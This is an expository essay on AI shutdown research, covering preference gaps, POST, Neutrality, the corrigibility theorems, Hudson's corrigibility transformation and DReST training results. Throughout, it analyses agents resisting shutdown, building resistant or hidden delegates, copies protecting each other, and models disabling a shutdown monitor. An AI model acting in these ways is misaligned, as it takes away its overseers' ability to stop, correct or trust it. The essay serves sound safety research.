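# Whether preference gaps survive delegation, succession and collective choice

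## What a preference gap is and why shutdown proposals use one

An agent has a preference gap between two options when it prefers neither and would still prefer neither if one were slightly improved. Decision theorists call such options incomparable, and they call preferences with gaps incomplete. The textbook model of a rational agent excludes gaps because it assumes that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal.

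The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training AI agents to have a preference gap between shutting down earlier and shutting down later. He reasons that an agent with no preference either way will not give up anything to stay switched on. Even if this works for a single agent, the gap may not carry over when agents create other agents to do part of their work, when developers copy and replace them, or when several agents act together as a group.

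### Gaps and ties

The usual way to find a preference gap is the small-improvement test. Suppose a customer has no preference between mint and pistachio ice cream, but prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint. If they are indifferent between mint and pistachio, any improvement to one, however slight, will make them prefer it to the other, so they will prefer mint with chips to pistachio. If they still have no preference between mint with chips and pistachio, they have a preference gap between mint and pistachio.

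*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) calls an improved version of an option a sweetening and a worsened version a souring. An agent with no preference between two options is indifferent if every sweetening or souring of either would create a preference, and has a preference gap if at least one would not. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* gives an everyday example of each. Someone choosing between two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills is indifferent, since one more bill in either would create a preference. Someone choosing between careers as an accountant and a clown, at suitable salaries, probably has a preference gap, since a dollar more on one salary would not create a preference.

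Economists more often start from weak preference, where weakly preferring X to Y means ranking X at least as high as Y. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) also takes this approach. An agent is then indifferent between two options when it weakly prefers each to the other, and has a preference gap between them when it weakly prefers neither. Its preferences are complete when it has no gaps. The two sets of definitions coincide if weak preference is transitive and the options include the sweetenings that would expose a gap.

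Thornley defines an artificial agent's preferences by its behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it would deterministically choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them stochastically. Ties also produce stochastic choice, so telling a gap from a tie requires improving one option slightly and observing the agent's choices again. Under a rival definition, associated with the researcher John Wentworth, an agent lacks a preference between two options if it would not trade whichever one it already holds for the other. An agent with a gap in this sense keeps its current option rather than choosing at random.

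People report preference gaps when an experiment lets them. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked subjects to rank simple money gambles and let them say they could not. In the main sample, 39% of subjects said this at least once, though in only about 3% of comparisons. Subjects who felt sure of the odds reported gaps nearly as often as those who did not (36% against 43%), so unsettled tastes seem to explain more of the gaps than unsettled beliefs.

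### Sets of utility functions

A single utility function gives every option a number, and any two numbers are either unequal or equal, so one function can represent only complete preferences. The standard way to represent gaps is to use several functions at once. With U as the set, the rule is:

X is weakly preferred to Y if and only if E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every u in U

Here X and Y are lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and E[u(X)] is the expected utility of X under the function u. The agent has a preference gap between X and Y if one function in the set gives X a higher expected utility than Y and another gives Y a higher expected utility than X. If the set contains only one function, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility.

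*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) recounts that in 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok found necessary and sufficient conditions for preferences to fit this rule, and that the utility set is essentially unique. Robert Aumann's 1962 condition is weaker, according to *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018). It requires u(x) to be greater than u(y) if the agent prefers x to y, but not the converse. A function that meets Aumann's condition also ranks pairs that the agent does not rank. A complete ranking that keeps all the agent's preferences and fills its gaps in this way is called a completion.

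Suppose an agent makes paperclips and faces four possible runs. A run, or trajectory, is a whole sequence of states and actions up to shutdown. In the short runs, s1 and s2, the agent works for one step and shuts down. In the long runs, l1 and l2, it works for two. It makes one more paperclip in s2 than in s1, and one more in l2 than in l1. Its utility set contains a function for each number c between −2 and 2, and each function gives s1, s2, l1 and l2 the utilities (0, 1, c, 1 + c). The functions differ only in c, which is the utility of a long run minus that of the matching short run.

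| Comparison | Difference in utility | Values for c from −2 to 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| s2 against s1 | 1 | always 1 | s2 preferred |
| l2 against l1 | 1 | always 1 | l2 preferred |
| l1 against s1 | c | −2 to 2 | gap |
| l2 against s1 | 1 + c | −1 to 3 | gap |
| l1 against s2 | c − 1 | −3 to 1 | gap |
| l2 against s2 | c | −2 to 2 | gap |

The small-improvement test gives the same result, because the agent still has no preference between the long run and s1 after a definite improvement from l1 to l2.

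A large enough improvement can close these gaps. For example, another long run worth 3 + c would be worth at least 1 under every function, so it would beat s1. Human gaps are probably like this too, as Thornley concedes. Adding a billion dollars to the clown's salary would settle the choice of career. The shutdown proposal needs gaps that no improvement can close, so if there is no limit to how good a run can be, c must range without limit.

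### Why complete preferences make trouble for shutdown

Thornley formulates the shutdown problem as that of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues showed how this goes wrong for an agent that maximises a single utility function.

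The agent in *Corrigibility* acts once, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. It gets its ordinary utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed payoff for shutting down if somebody does. If that payoff is too low, the agent may have a reason to prevent a press. Suppose its ordinary work is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can lower that probability to 0.1, but doing so reduces the value of its work to 9. Not interfering is then worth 5 plus half the payoff, and interfering is worth 8.1 plus a tenth of it, so the agent interferes if the payoff is below 7.75. The paper's first theorem generalises this result by showing that if an action makes a press less likely but sets back the agent's ordinary goals, a low enough payoff will make the agent take that action.

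The second theorem covers the opposite case, in which the agent prefers that the button be pressed. If the agent can raise the chance of a press to 0.9 by giving up 1 unit, it will do so once the payoff exceeds 10.25. An agent that cannot reach the button might then do harm to get the programmers to press it.

If the payoff after a press is between 7.75 and 10.25, the agent leaves the button alone. That range narrows as the agent loses less by interfering, and when it loses nothing, only a payoff of 10 works. Soares and colleagues therefore consider setting the payoff equal to the most the agent could get without a press, which makes the agent indifferent. Indifference, however, is the kind of lack of preference that disappears when either option is slightly improved.

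Thornley generalizes this fragility in a theorem about complete preferences. If preferences are complete, transitive and independent of which other options are available, then every lack of preference is a tie, so anything better than one tied option is also better than the other. Suppose an agent with such preferences prefers discovering more facts to fewer, and can face six short runs, with zero to five facts, and six long runs with the same range. Of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, the agent can lack a preference in at most six. In each of the remaining 30 or more, it prefers either earlier or later shutdown.

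The four paperclip runs show the same thing on a smaller scale. An agent with complete preferences has a single value of c, and it is closest to neutral when c = 0, which ties s1 with l1 and s2 with l2. Even then, it prefers l2 to s1, so it has a reason to delay shutdown when choosing between those two, and it prefers s2 to l1, so it has a reason to hasten shutdown when choosing between those.

Thornley's other two theorems connect such preferences to behavior. If an agent can think one step ahead, prefers better chances of getting what it prefers, and does not mind tampering with the button as such, it will reliably act to prevent a press when it prefers the outcome without one, and to cause a press when it prefers the outcome with one. Having to give something up in order to tamper will not reliably stop an agent. If a complete agent is patient enough to give up a little utility now for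 more later in even one case, it will in some cases give up something at an early step to change whether shutdown comes at a later one.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this leaves out what happens when a person asks the agent to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on would be dangerous, so an agent that cares about human wishes would no longer be indifferent to tampering. The objection is fair if the theorems are read as predictions. But it does not change the arithmetic of completeness, and it depends on the agent caring enough about what people want, which designers of shutdown schemes would prefer not to rely on.

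### POST and neutrality

Thornley's solution is to give up completeness. Under Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, an agent has preferences between many pairs of runs of equal length and lacks a preference between every pair of runs of different length. These lacks of preference have to be gaps, because the agent can prefer l2 to l1 and still choose at random between s1 and either of them. The paperclip agent satisfies POST over its four runs, and Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents in gridworlds to choose this way. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also connects shutdown with incomplete preferences. It attaches an on-off instruction to every act and requires that preferences over the acts stay independent of preferences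 over the instruction.

An agent that chose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it would not be very reassuring. Thornley answers that a competent agent in the real world always chooses between lotteries that give every run length some positive probability. This is because an agent that assigns a length probability zero, and updates on evidence in the standard way, can never raise that probability again. Resisting makes a late shutdown more likely but not certain. Resisting and allowing shutdown are therefore what Thornley calls same-length lotteries, which give positive probability to exactly the same lengths, and a POST agent can prefer one to the other.

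Thornley argues from the example of an ice cream shop where a wheel picks a customer's free flavour. The customer has no preference among the flavours on the wheel, so when the server offers to bias it for a dollar, the customer keeps the dollar. This holds whether the lack of preference is a tie or a preference gap. The same reasoning about run lengths gives Neutrality: the agent won't give up anything to shift probability between earlier and later shutdown. Formally, when lotteries X and Y give positive probability to the same run lengths, the agent deterministically chooses X if it weakly prefers X to Y conditional on each length and strictly prefers X conditional on at least one.

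Thornley's main illustration fits the four runs exactly:

- Allow gives s2 with probability 0.9 and l2 with probability 0.1.
- Resist gives s1 with probability 0.1 and l1 with probability 0.9.

Resisting loses the agent one paperclip but makes the long run nine times as likely. With Thornley's figures, the agent makes two paperclips in the second step, so c = 2 for an agent that simply counts paperclips. That agent expects 1.2 paperclips from allowing shutdown and 1.8 from resisting, so it resists. A neutral agent compares s2 with s1 and l2 with l1, finds Allow better in both comparisons, and allows shutdown.

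The utility set does not yield this result. Under the function with value c, Allow beats Resist by 1 − 0.8c, which is positive for c below 1.25 and negative above it. Because the functions disagree, the rule for utility sets makes this another preference gap, and the agent would choose at random. The problem is general, because preferences that fit a utility set obey the axiom of Independence, on which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes their order. Neutral agents violate this axiom. Suppose X gives 1 paperclip in a short run (probability 0.8) or 6 in a long run (0.2), and Y gives 1 in a short run (0.2) or 5 in a long run (0.8). A neutral agent prefers X. If each is mixed half and half with a certain long run worth 1, the mixture with X averages about 1.8 conditional on a long run and the mixture with Y about 2.8, so the preference flips.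 A utility set therefore describes how a POST agent compares runs well, but it describes how a neutral agent chooses between risky actions poorly.

Neutrality keeps an agent from resisting shutdown when resisting uses up resources that it could have spent on its goals. Thornley thinks this holds in almost all situations and discusses some exceptions. For example, an agent might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. It might also treat having resisted and survived as evidence of its own power, and so expect more from long runs in which it has resisted.

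Neutrality on its own leaves many ordinary choices open. Suppose an agent can add $1 to its user's account now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The first is better if shutdown comes early and the second if it comes late, so Neutrality does not rank them. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, from Neutrality, transitivity and a weakened form of Independence. For same-length lotteries X and Y over finitely many lengths, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

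Σ uₗ(Xₗ) > Σ uₗ(Yₗ)

where the sum runs over the possible lengths l, Xₗ is the lottery X conditional on length l, and uₗ is the agent's utility function for runs of that length. An expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of the length. The neutral+ agent leaves those probabilities out, and so behaves like someone who is certain that nothing they do affects when they will die. With dollars as utilities, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests.

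For the sum to make sense, a unit of utility in a short run has to count the same as a unit in a long one. Training ensures this by making the agent indifferent between suitable pairs of lotteries. The paperclip agent already has the right pattern, since an even chance of s2 or l1 and an even chance of s1 or l2 are both worth (1 + c)/2, whatever c is. This leaves the value of c open, but under Neutrality+ it doesn't affect the comparison. Allow scores 2 + c and Resist scores c, so Allow scores 2 more for every function in the set.

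Thornley points out an odd consequence of this. A neutral+ agent has complete preferences over same-length lotteries, so if it faces only those choices in deployment, its gaps never show up directly in its behaviour. Training instils the gaps through choices between runs of different length, and in deployment they are the reason the agent ignores the odds of early shutdown.

Ignoring those odds can lead an agent to choose badly. In one of Thornley's cases, an agent can earn its user $1 by honest work, with a 99% chance of carrying on to earn another $100, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of being caught and shut down first. Work is worth $100 in expectation and theft $3, but the neutral agent steals, because theft brings in a dollar more than work when the two are compared over runs of the same length. Thorstad calls this sort of loss a safety tax and notes that it can grow without limit as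 the rewards of a longer run increase. Thornley replies that an agent that lets people shut it down also lets them retrain it to dislike stealing. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the gap survives the retraining.

### Keeping the preferences and keeping the gaps

Soares and colleagues saw early on that a shutdown scheme has to outlast the agent it was built for. One of their requirements is that an agent should have reason to construct subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands. If an agent's good behaviour rests on a preference gap, we need to ask whether the delegate, successor or group that comes after it keeps its preferences, and whether it also keeps its gaps.

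An agent can lose all its preference gaps while keeping all its preferences. An ordinary expected utility maximiser with c = 2 still prefers s2 to s1 and l2 to l1, so it has every preference that the original paperclip agent had among the four runs. It is a completion and has no gaps. It ranks both long runs above both short ones and resists shutdown in Thornley's example. An observer could easily miss the change, because the completion and a neutral+ agent make the same choices as long as the chance of early shutdown stays at one half whatever the agent does. Their choices differ only when an action changes that chance.

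Some gaps can also close while others remain. If c ranges only from −0.5 to 0.5, the new agent still has gaps between s1 and l1 and between s2 and l2, but it now prefers l2 to s1 and s2 to l1. An agent can also keep its gaps but lose its preferences. If we add to the original set some functions that rate s1 above s2 and l1 above l2, all four short-long gaps survive but both of the old preferences disappear, so the agent has no preference about when it shuts down or how many paperclips it makes.

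## Choosing a subagent: why the gap is not passed on automatically

Delegation is a choice like any other. The agent compares the delegates it could create or instruct, and the option of doing the work itself, by what each would bring about. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses the general problem under the name "robust delegation". A successor is only worth making if it is more capable than its maker, and the maker has to trust it to pursue the right goals while it learns things the maker never knew. The usual worry is that a delegate will fail its principal, the agent it works for. A shutdown scheme can also fail when the delegate serves its principal perfectly, because the delegate may lack the preference gap that kept the principal from resisting shutdown.

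### Delegates without gaps

Suppose a principal with a utility set U hands a decision to a delegate that maximises a single function u from that set. At a minimum, the delegate should never pick an option when the principal prefers another available one. A delegate with no preference gaps can meet this requirement, as long as u lies in the interior of U. This result is a short derivation from the utility-set rule, not a published theorem.

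If the principal prefers Y to X, every function in U rates Y at least as high as X, and some function v rates it higher. We can assume that any mixture of two functions in U is also in U, since adding the mixtures changes none of the principal's preferences. An interior function u is then a mixture of v and some other function w in the set:

u = t·v + (1 − t)·w, with 0 < t < 1

Y's advantage over X under u is the same mixture of its advantages under v and w. That advantage is positive under v and not negative under w, so Y scores higher than X under u and the delegate does not pick X.

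The paperclip agent's utility set gives s1, s2, l1 and l2 the utilities (0, 1, c, 1 + c), with c between −2 and 2. A delegate with c = 1.5 therefore never picks an option over one that this principal prefers. Like the completion with c = 2, it keeps both of the principal's same-length preferences and ranks every long run above every short one.

However, a delegate with c = 2 is on the edge of the set and may choose a lottery over an option the principal prefers. The principal prefers s2 for certain to an even chance of s1 or l1, because 1 is greater than c/2 for every c in the set except c = 2, where they are equal. The delegate with c = 2 is therefore indifferent and may take the even chance. If c ranges without limit, there is no edge, and a delegate with any finite c is acceptable.

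A principal with preference gaps can prefer a delegate without them to one that shares them. Suppose the delegate must choose between s1 for certain, l1 for certain, and a 50-50 lottery between s2 and l1. The principal has no preference among these options, so a delegate with the same gaps picks at random, and its pick is worth 1/6 + c/2 on average. A delegate with c = 0 always picks the lottery, which is worth 1/2 + c/2. This is a third of a paperclip more, whatever the value of c, so the principal prefers the delegate with c = 0.

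This last example depends on options that make the run length certain. Thornley expects competent agents to face only options that leave some chance of every length. A neutral principal would then prefer the even chance to the other two, and a neutral delegate would pick it too.

### Whose run length counts

Under POST, a run lasts until the agent itself shuts down. The agent can therefore have preferences about how long a delegate keeps running, as it can about other facts about the world.

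In an invented example, an agent's payoff depends on what it does and on whether it shuts down early or late. Building a delegate lowers that payoff by 1. The delegate resists shutdown and makes 5 paperclips whatever happens to the agent.

| Option | Payoff if the agent shuts down early | Payoff if it shuts down late |
|---|---|---|
| No delegate | 3 | 8 |
| Pay 1 to delay its own shutdown | 2 | 7 |
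| Build a delegate that resists shutdown | 7 | 12 |

A neutral agent refuses the second option because it is worse than the first at both lengths. It refuses even if paying would raise the chance of late shutdown from 10% to 90%, and so raise its expected payoff from 3.5 to 6.5. But the third option is better than the first at both lengths, so the same condition requires the agent to build the delegate.

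The agent might be able to build a more obedient delegate that shuts down whenever the agent does. Suppose this delegate makes only 2 paperclips before an early shutdown and the full 5 before a late one, for payoffs of 4 and 12. The resistant delegate does better if shutdown is early and equally well if it is late, so a neutral agent builds the resistant one.

If making the delegate resistant lowers the payoff at each length by r, Neutrality no longer determines the choice. Under Neutrality+, which adds up the payoffs at each length, the resistant delegate scores 19 − 2r and the obedient one 16, so the agent builds the resistant delegate if r is below 1.5. Any loss is enough to stop the agent from resisting its own shutdown, but to stop it from building a resistant delegate, the loss must be larger than the benefit, as it would for an agent that was not neutral at all.

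These payoffs assume that the agent cares about paperclips made after it shuts down. If designers could train it to ignore everything after that point, the resistant delegate would be worth only 4 when shutdown is early, the same as the obedient one, and the agent would choose the obedient one if resistance took any extra resources. But the agent would still have reason to protect its delegates while it was running, and it would be careless about anything it left behind, such as unattended machinery.

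Thornley works through a related case in which an agent can build a robot to protect itself from shutdown. The agent will earn $1 in each of two steps, and then a coin is tossed. On one result, the agent will certainly reach a third step but earn nothing from it. On the other, the third step is worth $3, but the agent will probably shut down before reaching it. The robot must be built in advance, and it resists shutdown only if the third step is worth $3. A two-step run is worth $2 with or without the robot, but the average three-step run rises from $2.50 to about $3.33, because a larger share of those runs now earn the $3. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot if it is free.

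Thornley answers that such arrangements cost something, and that a neutral+ agent would not build the robot at a price of $1. That is right, but on the same figures the agent would build it at any price below about 42 cents.

### Copying and hiding

Thornley concedes that it is hard to ensure that agents always prefer to create delegates that accept shutdown, but has two replies. The first is that artificial agents are easy to copy. If an agent makes delegates by copying its own parameters, they will be as neutral as it is. To get an equally capable delegate that is not neutral, the agent would probably have to train one, and it would then face its own alignment problem of getting the delegate to do what it wants. The second reply is that people can watch for the creation of non-neutral agents, and train against it, more easily than they can guard against every form of shutdown resistance.

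In the example, the obedient delegate is an exact copy of the agent, and Thornley is assuming that r is greater than 1.5. This is plausible if training is expensive and the delegate has little to do. But the threshold rises with the value of the work the delegate could do after an early shutdown. If the resistant delegate's payoff in that case were 107 instead of 7, the agent would choose that delegate for any r below 51.5.

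The agent may also be able to get a non-neutral delegate without training one. It could write ordinary software, use another developer's model, or tell a copy of itself to keep working no matter what. Some evidence suggests that instructions alone can make a large difference. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the prompt made passing the tests the goal and mentioned that the models could disable the monitor, they disabled it about 73% of the time. When the prompt instead gave them a goal designed to make agents accept shutdown, the figure fell to 1%. Nobody had trained these models to be neutral, though, and trained neutrality might be harder to override with instructions.

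Exact copying has another weakness, which comes from how POST measures length. A copy is neutral about how long it runs itself, but not about how long the original runs. Suppose the copy can keep the original running by giving up 1 paperclip, and the original will then make 5 more. The copy gains 4 whether its own run is short or long, so Neutrality requires it to protect the original. The original has the same reason to protect the copy, so two agents that would each accept their own shutdown could resist each other's. A single signal that always stopped both would remove this incentive, because neither could then prolong the other's run without prolonging its own.

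Thornley also replies that people will probably notice what the agent is doing. A POST agent will not pay to make early shutdown less likely, so it will not pay to build its delegates in secret. In Thornley's example, building the robot secretly costs $1 and brings a 1% chance of immediate shutdown, while building it openly costs 50 cents and brings a 99% chance, so a neutral agent builds it openly.

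In that illustration, discovery affects only how long the agent runs. In practice, people who found an unauthorised delegate would surely remove it too. If they removed it and let the agent carry on, building openly would yield 2 if the agent shut down early and 7 if it shut down late, because the agent would have spent resources on a delegate and got nothing from it. Suppose that hiding the delegate always works and reduces the payoff by a further 1. Hiding then yields 6 if the agent shuts down early and 11 if late. Both are better than building openly, so a neutral agent hides the delegate. If people might not discover an openly built delegate, hiding is still better when the chance of discovery is above 20%.

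People could instead shut down both the agent and the delegate as soon as they found the delegate. If nothing else could cause such an early shutdown, nobody would have found the delegate in any longer run, so the agent would gain nothing by hiding it. But the threat of shutdown would not deter the agent from building the delegate. The agent would lose 1 in the run that ended at once and gain 4 in each of the two longer runs, and a neutral+ agent ignores how likely each run is. Removing only the delegate does deter open building once the chance of discovery is above 80%, but it gives the agent a reason to hide the delegate.

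### Counting the descendants' running time

An obvious repair is to include delegates in the definition of run length, so that a run lasts until the agent, its delegates, their delegates and so on have all shut down. A delegate that kept going after the agent's early shutdown would then make the run longer, and the agent would have no preference for a longer run.

This gives the right result in the example. An obedient delegate yields 4 in a short run and 12 in a long one. A resistant delegate yields at most 4 if people manage to stop everything early. Otherwise it yields 7 or 12, depending on when the agent itself shuts down. The obedient delegate is at least as good at each length and better in long runs, so a neutral agent builds it.

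However, the new definition can undo the original protection. Suppose one of the descendants, perhaps a harmless maintenance script, is certain to run until late. The run is then long no matter when the agent itself shuts down, so POST allows the agent to prefer shutting down late to shutting down early. It would now pay 1 to raise its chance of late shutdown from 10% to 90%, because paying raises the expected payoff from 3.5 to 6.5.

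We could instead record a separate running time for the agent and each of its descendants, and require a preference gap between any two runs whose records differ. The agent would then pay nothing to keep itself or any descendant running longer. But a run with a delegate has a different record from a run without one, so the agent would also pay nothing to create a delegate. It would turn down an obedient delegate that cost 1 and made 5 paperclips. This would add to Thorstad's safety tax, since the agent would give up most of the benefits of delegation.

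Both definitions also require us to decide what counts as a descendant. A copy clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a program the agent wrote, a commercial model it paid to use or a company it founded should count.

### The demand that new agents be corrigible

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and if any new agents it creates are corrigible too. Thornley's three-part statement of the shutdown problem leaves out this second requirement, and Thorstad explicitly sets it aside. Soares and colleagues tested their own best candidate against the requirement, and the candidate failed.

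The candidate was a version of Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference method. It replaces the fixed payoff after a button press with a separate shutdown utility plus a correction. The correction is the ordinary utility the agent would have expected without a press minus the shutdown utility it expects with one. This makes a press and no press equally good in expectation, whatever the agent does first, so the agent chooses its first action as if nobody will ever press the button.

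Soares and colleagues imagine such an agent writing the software that controls heavy machinery on a construction project. Suppose machinery that stops on command has an ordinary utility of 10 and a shutdown utility of 0. Machinery that ignores the command is slightly easier to program, so its ordinary utility is 10.01, but its shutdown utility is −1,000 because it would be disastrous if people needed to stop it. The correction is 10 in the first case and 1,010.01 in the second, so the agent expects 10 from the safe machinery and 10.01 from the dangerous kind, and it builds the dangerous kind. More generally, their sixth theorem shows that the agent will accept any loss of shutdown utility for even the smallest gain in ordinary utility. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) likewise concludes that utility indifference and a related method called interruptibility do not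 ensure that subagents and successors inherit an agent's acceptance of shutdown.

A neutral agent, by contrast, does take account of what happens if it shuts down early. POST would also allow it to dislike creating delegates that resist shutdown, as long as the dislike applied between runs of the same length. In the paperclip example, a dislike worth more than 1.5 at each length would make it choose the obedient delegate. But the dislike has to be larger than whatever the agent could gain from a resistant delegate, and designers would have to train it in directly. Thornley's proposal was meant to work even if designers failed to train a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

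It is also unclear how many resources an agent should devote to keeping its delegates obedient. Soares and colleagues point out that the answer cannot be "at all costs", because an agent with that instruction might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They see a tension between this demand and the demand that the agent otherwise pursue its ordinary goals.

### Hudson's alternative

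One of Hudson's two criticisms of Thornley's proposal is that it can reduce performance, which Thorstad also argues. In Thorstad's example, an agent collects coins on a grid for two steps, or for five if it presses a button. An agent trained to be neutral chooses at random between the two lengths.

The other criticism is that the proposal does not ensure corrigibility, because the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. Suppose people have ordered a shutdown and the agent has one chance in a thousand of surviving it. The agent can use its last step before the shutdown to save the user's files, which is worth 1 if it shuts down and nothing if it survives. Or it can prepare for the next step, which is worth 3 if it survives and nothing if it shuts down. Under Neutrality+, the agent compares 1 with 3 and leaves the files unsaved.

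Thornley's partial answer is that training can scale utility at each run length so that the agent acts as if it assigned any fixed probabilities we choose to the different lengths. If the longer run counts for a thousandth as much, the comparison is between 1 and 0.003, and the agent saves the files. But training has to fix these weights before anyone knows when a shutdown order will come. Weights that suit the moment after an order would make the agent neglect the future on an ordinary day, when it will almost certainly keep running. Still, the agent in this example is careless rather than resistant to shutdown, because it gives up nothing to improve its chance of surviving.

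Hudson's own method, the corrigibility transformation, changes the agent's goal instead of giving it preference gaps. An update is any change to the agent's goal that people request through an approved channel, including shutdown. The agent gets the ability to refuse updates for free, so it has no reason to pay for any other way of preventing them. The transformation then replaces its goal with the following reward:

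R(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ·[i = 1]

Here s is the situation and a is an action. The subscript is 0 if the agent refuses updates while acting and 1 if it accepts them. Q(s, a₀) is the total reward the agent would expect under its original goal if it took the action and refused all updates. The last term is a small bonus δ for accepting updates.

Suppose an agent expects 10 from walking straight to its target and refusing shutdown, and 9 from first detouring to a button that blocks shutdown requests. Under the new goal, walking straight there is worth 10 if it refuses shutdown and 10 + δ if it accepts, so it walks straight there and accepts. The agent receives the reward as soon as it selects an action and gives no weight to later rewards, so it has no reason to protect its goal.

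The recursive version extends this to delegates. The agent also gets the ability to refuse updates on behalf of all its descendants, and it values each action as if it would use that ability. In the paperclip example, the agent therefore values the obedient delegate as if nobody would ever stop it, which raises that delegate's payoffs from 4 and 12 to 7 and 12, the same as the resistant one's. Hudson then subtracts a penalty from every action that creates an agent whose goal is not recursively corrigible. A goal is recursively corrigible if it is corrigible itself and gives no reason to create agents that are not. The penalty is larger than the whole range of values the original goal can assign to actions, so no advantage of an incorrigible delegate can outweigh it.

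Hudson's Theorem 3.6 proves that the resulting goal is recursively corrigible, provided the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has. If the world responds only to what the agent does and not to which goal it has, the transformation also does not reduce performance until somebody requests an update. However, the theorem measures performance by the original goal with the penalty already included. If an incorrigible delegate would have served the original goal best, the agent still loses what that delegate would have contributed.

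Hudson's agent assigns a single value to each action, so it has no preference gaps to pass on. Its delegates inherit a willingness to accept updates, which is what people wanted the gap to provide.

The theorem assumes that we already know which actions create agents that are not recursively corrigible. Hudson leaves a full definition of such actions to later work and suggests that, in the short term, we could approximate them as actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That approximation would miss the construction machinery, which runs on software the agent wrote, and any delegate the agent hired or instructed by prompt. A complete list would also have to account for what each new agent would create.

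This assumption is awkward for Hudson because the basic transformation is designed to avoid such lists. Hudson argues that penalising particular ways of blocking updates will fail when there are too many to specify or when the agent notices one that people missed. Soares and colleagues had the same doubt about penalties, including a penalty for building agents without shutdown buttons. They expected a capable agent to search for ways to get what it wanted that the penalty's definition did not cover.

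Hudson can partly answer this objection. In the 2024 post *Simplifying Corrigibility*, Hudson argued that making subagents corrigible is "not anti-natural", and made a similar point about manipulation in the comments: if an agent is already indifferent to changes in its goal, a further preference against manipulating people does not conflict with its other preferences. The free power of refusal helps in a similar way with delegates. An agent that values obedient delegates as if nobody could stop them gains nothing from a delegate's resistance as such, so it has a reason to look for holes in the list only when an incorrigible delegate is better in some other way, such as by being cheaper to build or more capable.

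That could easily happen if the best available model came from a developer who had not made it corrigible. Hudson's three experiments, two with simple agents on grids and one with language models, tested whether an agent would accept updates to itself. They did not test what kind of agent it would create, so they do not show how it would behave in that situation.

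## Copies, retrained versions and new models as successors

Agents create successors, and so do developers, who copy a model onto more machines, train it further, use its outputs to train another model (distillation), or replace it with a model trained from scratch. No published experiment seems to have checked whether a preference gap survives any of these processes. The available evidence is indirect. It concerns how training creates a gap in a model and how other preferences pass from one model to another.

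### How DReST training produces a gap

Thornley and colleagues train agents with a reward they call Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small environment for many rounds, and its reward shrinks when it repeats a run length it has already chosen. For collecting a coin of value c in round i, it receives

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here n is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most coins it can collect in a run of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m makes the best short run worth as much as the best long run. The agent still earns more by collecting more coins within the length it chooses.

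Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.8 and the agent always collects everything it can. It earns 1 in the first round. In the second, it earns about 0.89 if it repeats its first length and 1.12 if it switches. Over 32 rounds, an agent that always chooses the longer length earns about 9 in total, while one that chooses by tossing a fair coin each round earns about 35 on average.

This only works if the agent cannot tell the rounds apart. An agent that could count rounds would earn about 55 by choosing the long run 16 times and then the short run 16 times, and each of its choices would be predictable. Designers therefore make every round look the same and give the agent no memory of earlier ones. The agent can then vary its run length only by choosing at random, which counts as lacking a preference under Thornley's behavioural definition.

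Two scores measure the result. The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l), where P(l) is the probability that it chooses length l. With two lengths, the score is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. This score does not measure whether an agent satisfies Neutrality. The usefulness score is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

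### What DReST-trained agents do

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural-network agents in gridworlds, where an agent moves between cells to collect coins. In one example, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it enters a cell that delays shutdown by one step. It can reach a coin worth 2 without the delay and a coin worth 4 with it. A perfect agent enters the delay cell half the time and, either way, collects the most valuable coin it can reach.

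The researchers trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them in gridworlds not used in training. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the task. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds two larger language models, which choose between shorter and longer runs on tasks such as writing a policy memo. In the table, "without DReST" means an ordinary reward for the first three agents and no extra training for the last two.

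| Agent | Neutrality score without DReST | Neutrality score with DReST | Usefulness score without DReST | Usefulness score with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld agent (PPO) | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Gridworld agent (A2C) | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.000 | 0.966 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

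The gridworld agents are less neutral than their scores might make them seem, since an agent that chose one length 79% of the time would score about 0.75. The agents' higher usefulness surprised the researchers, who suspect that choosing at random keeps agents from fitting the training gridworlds too closely.

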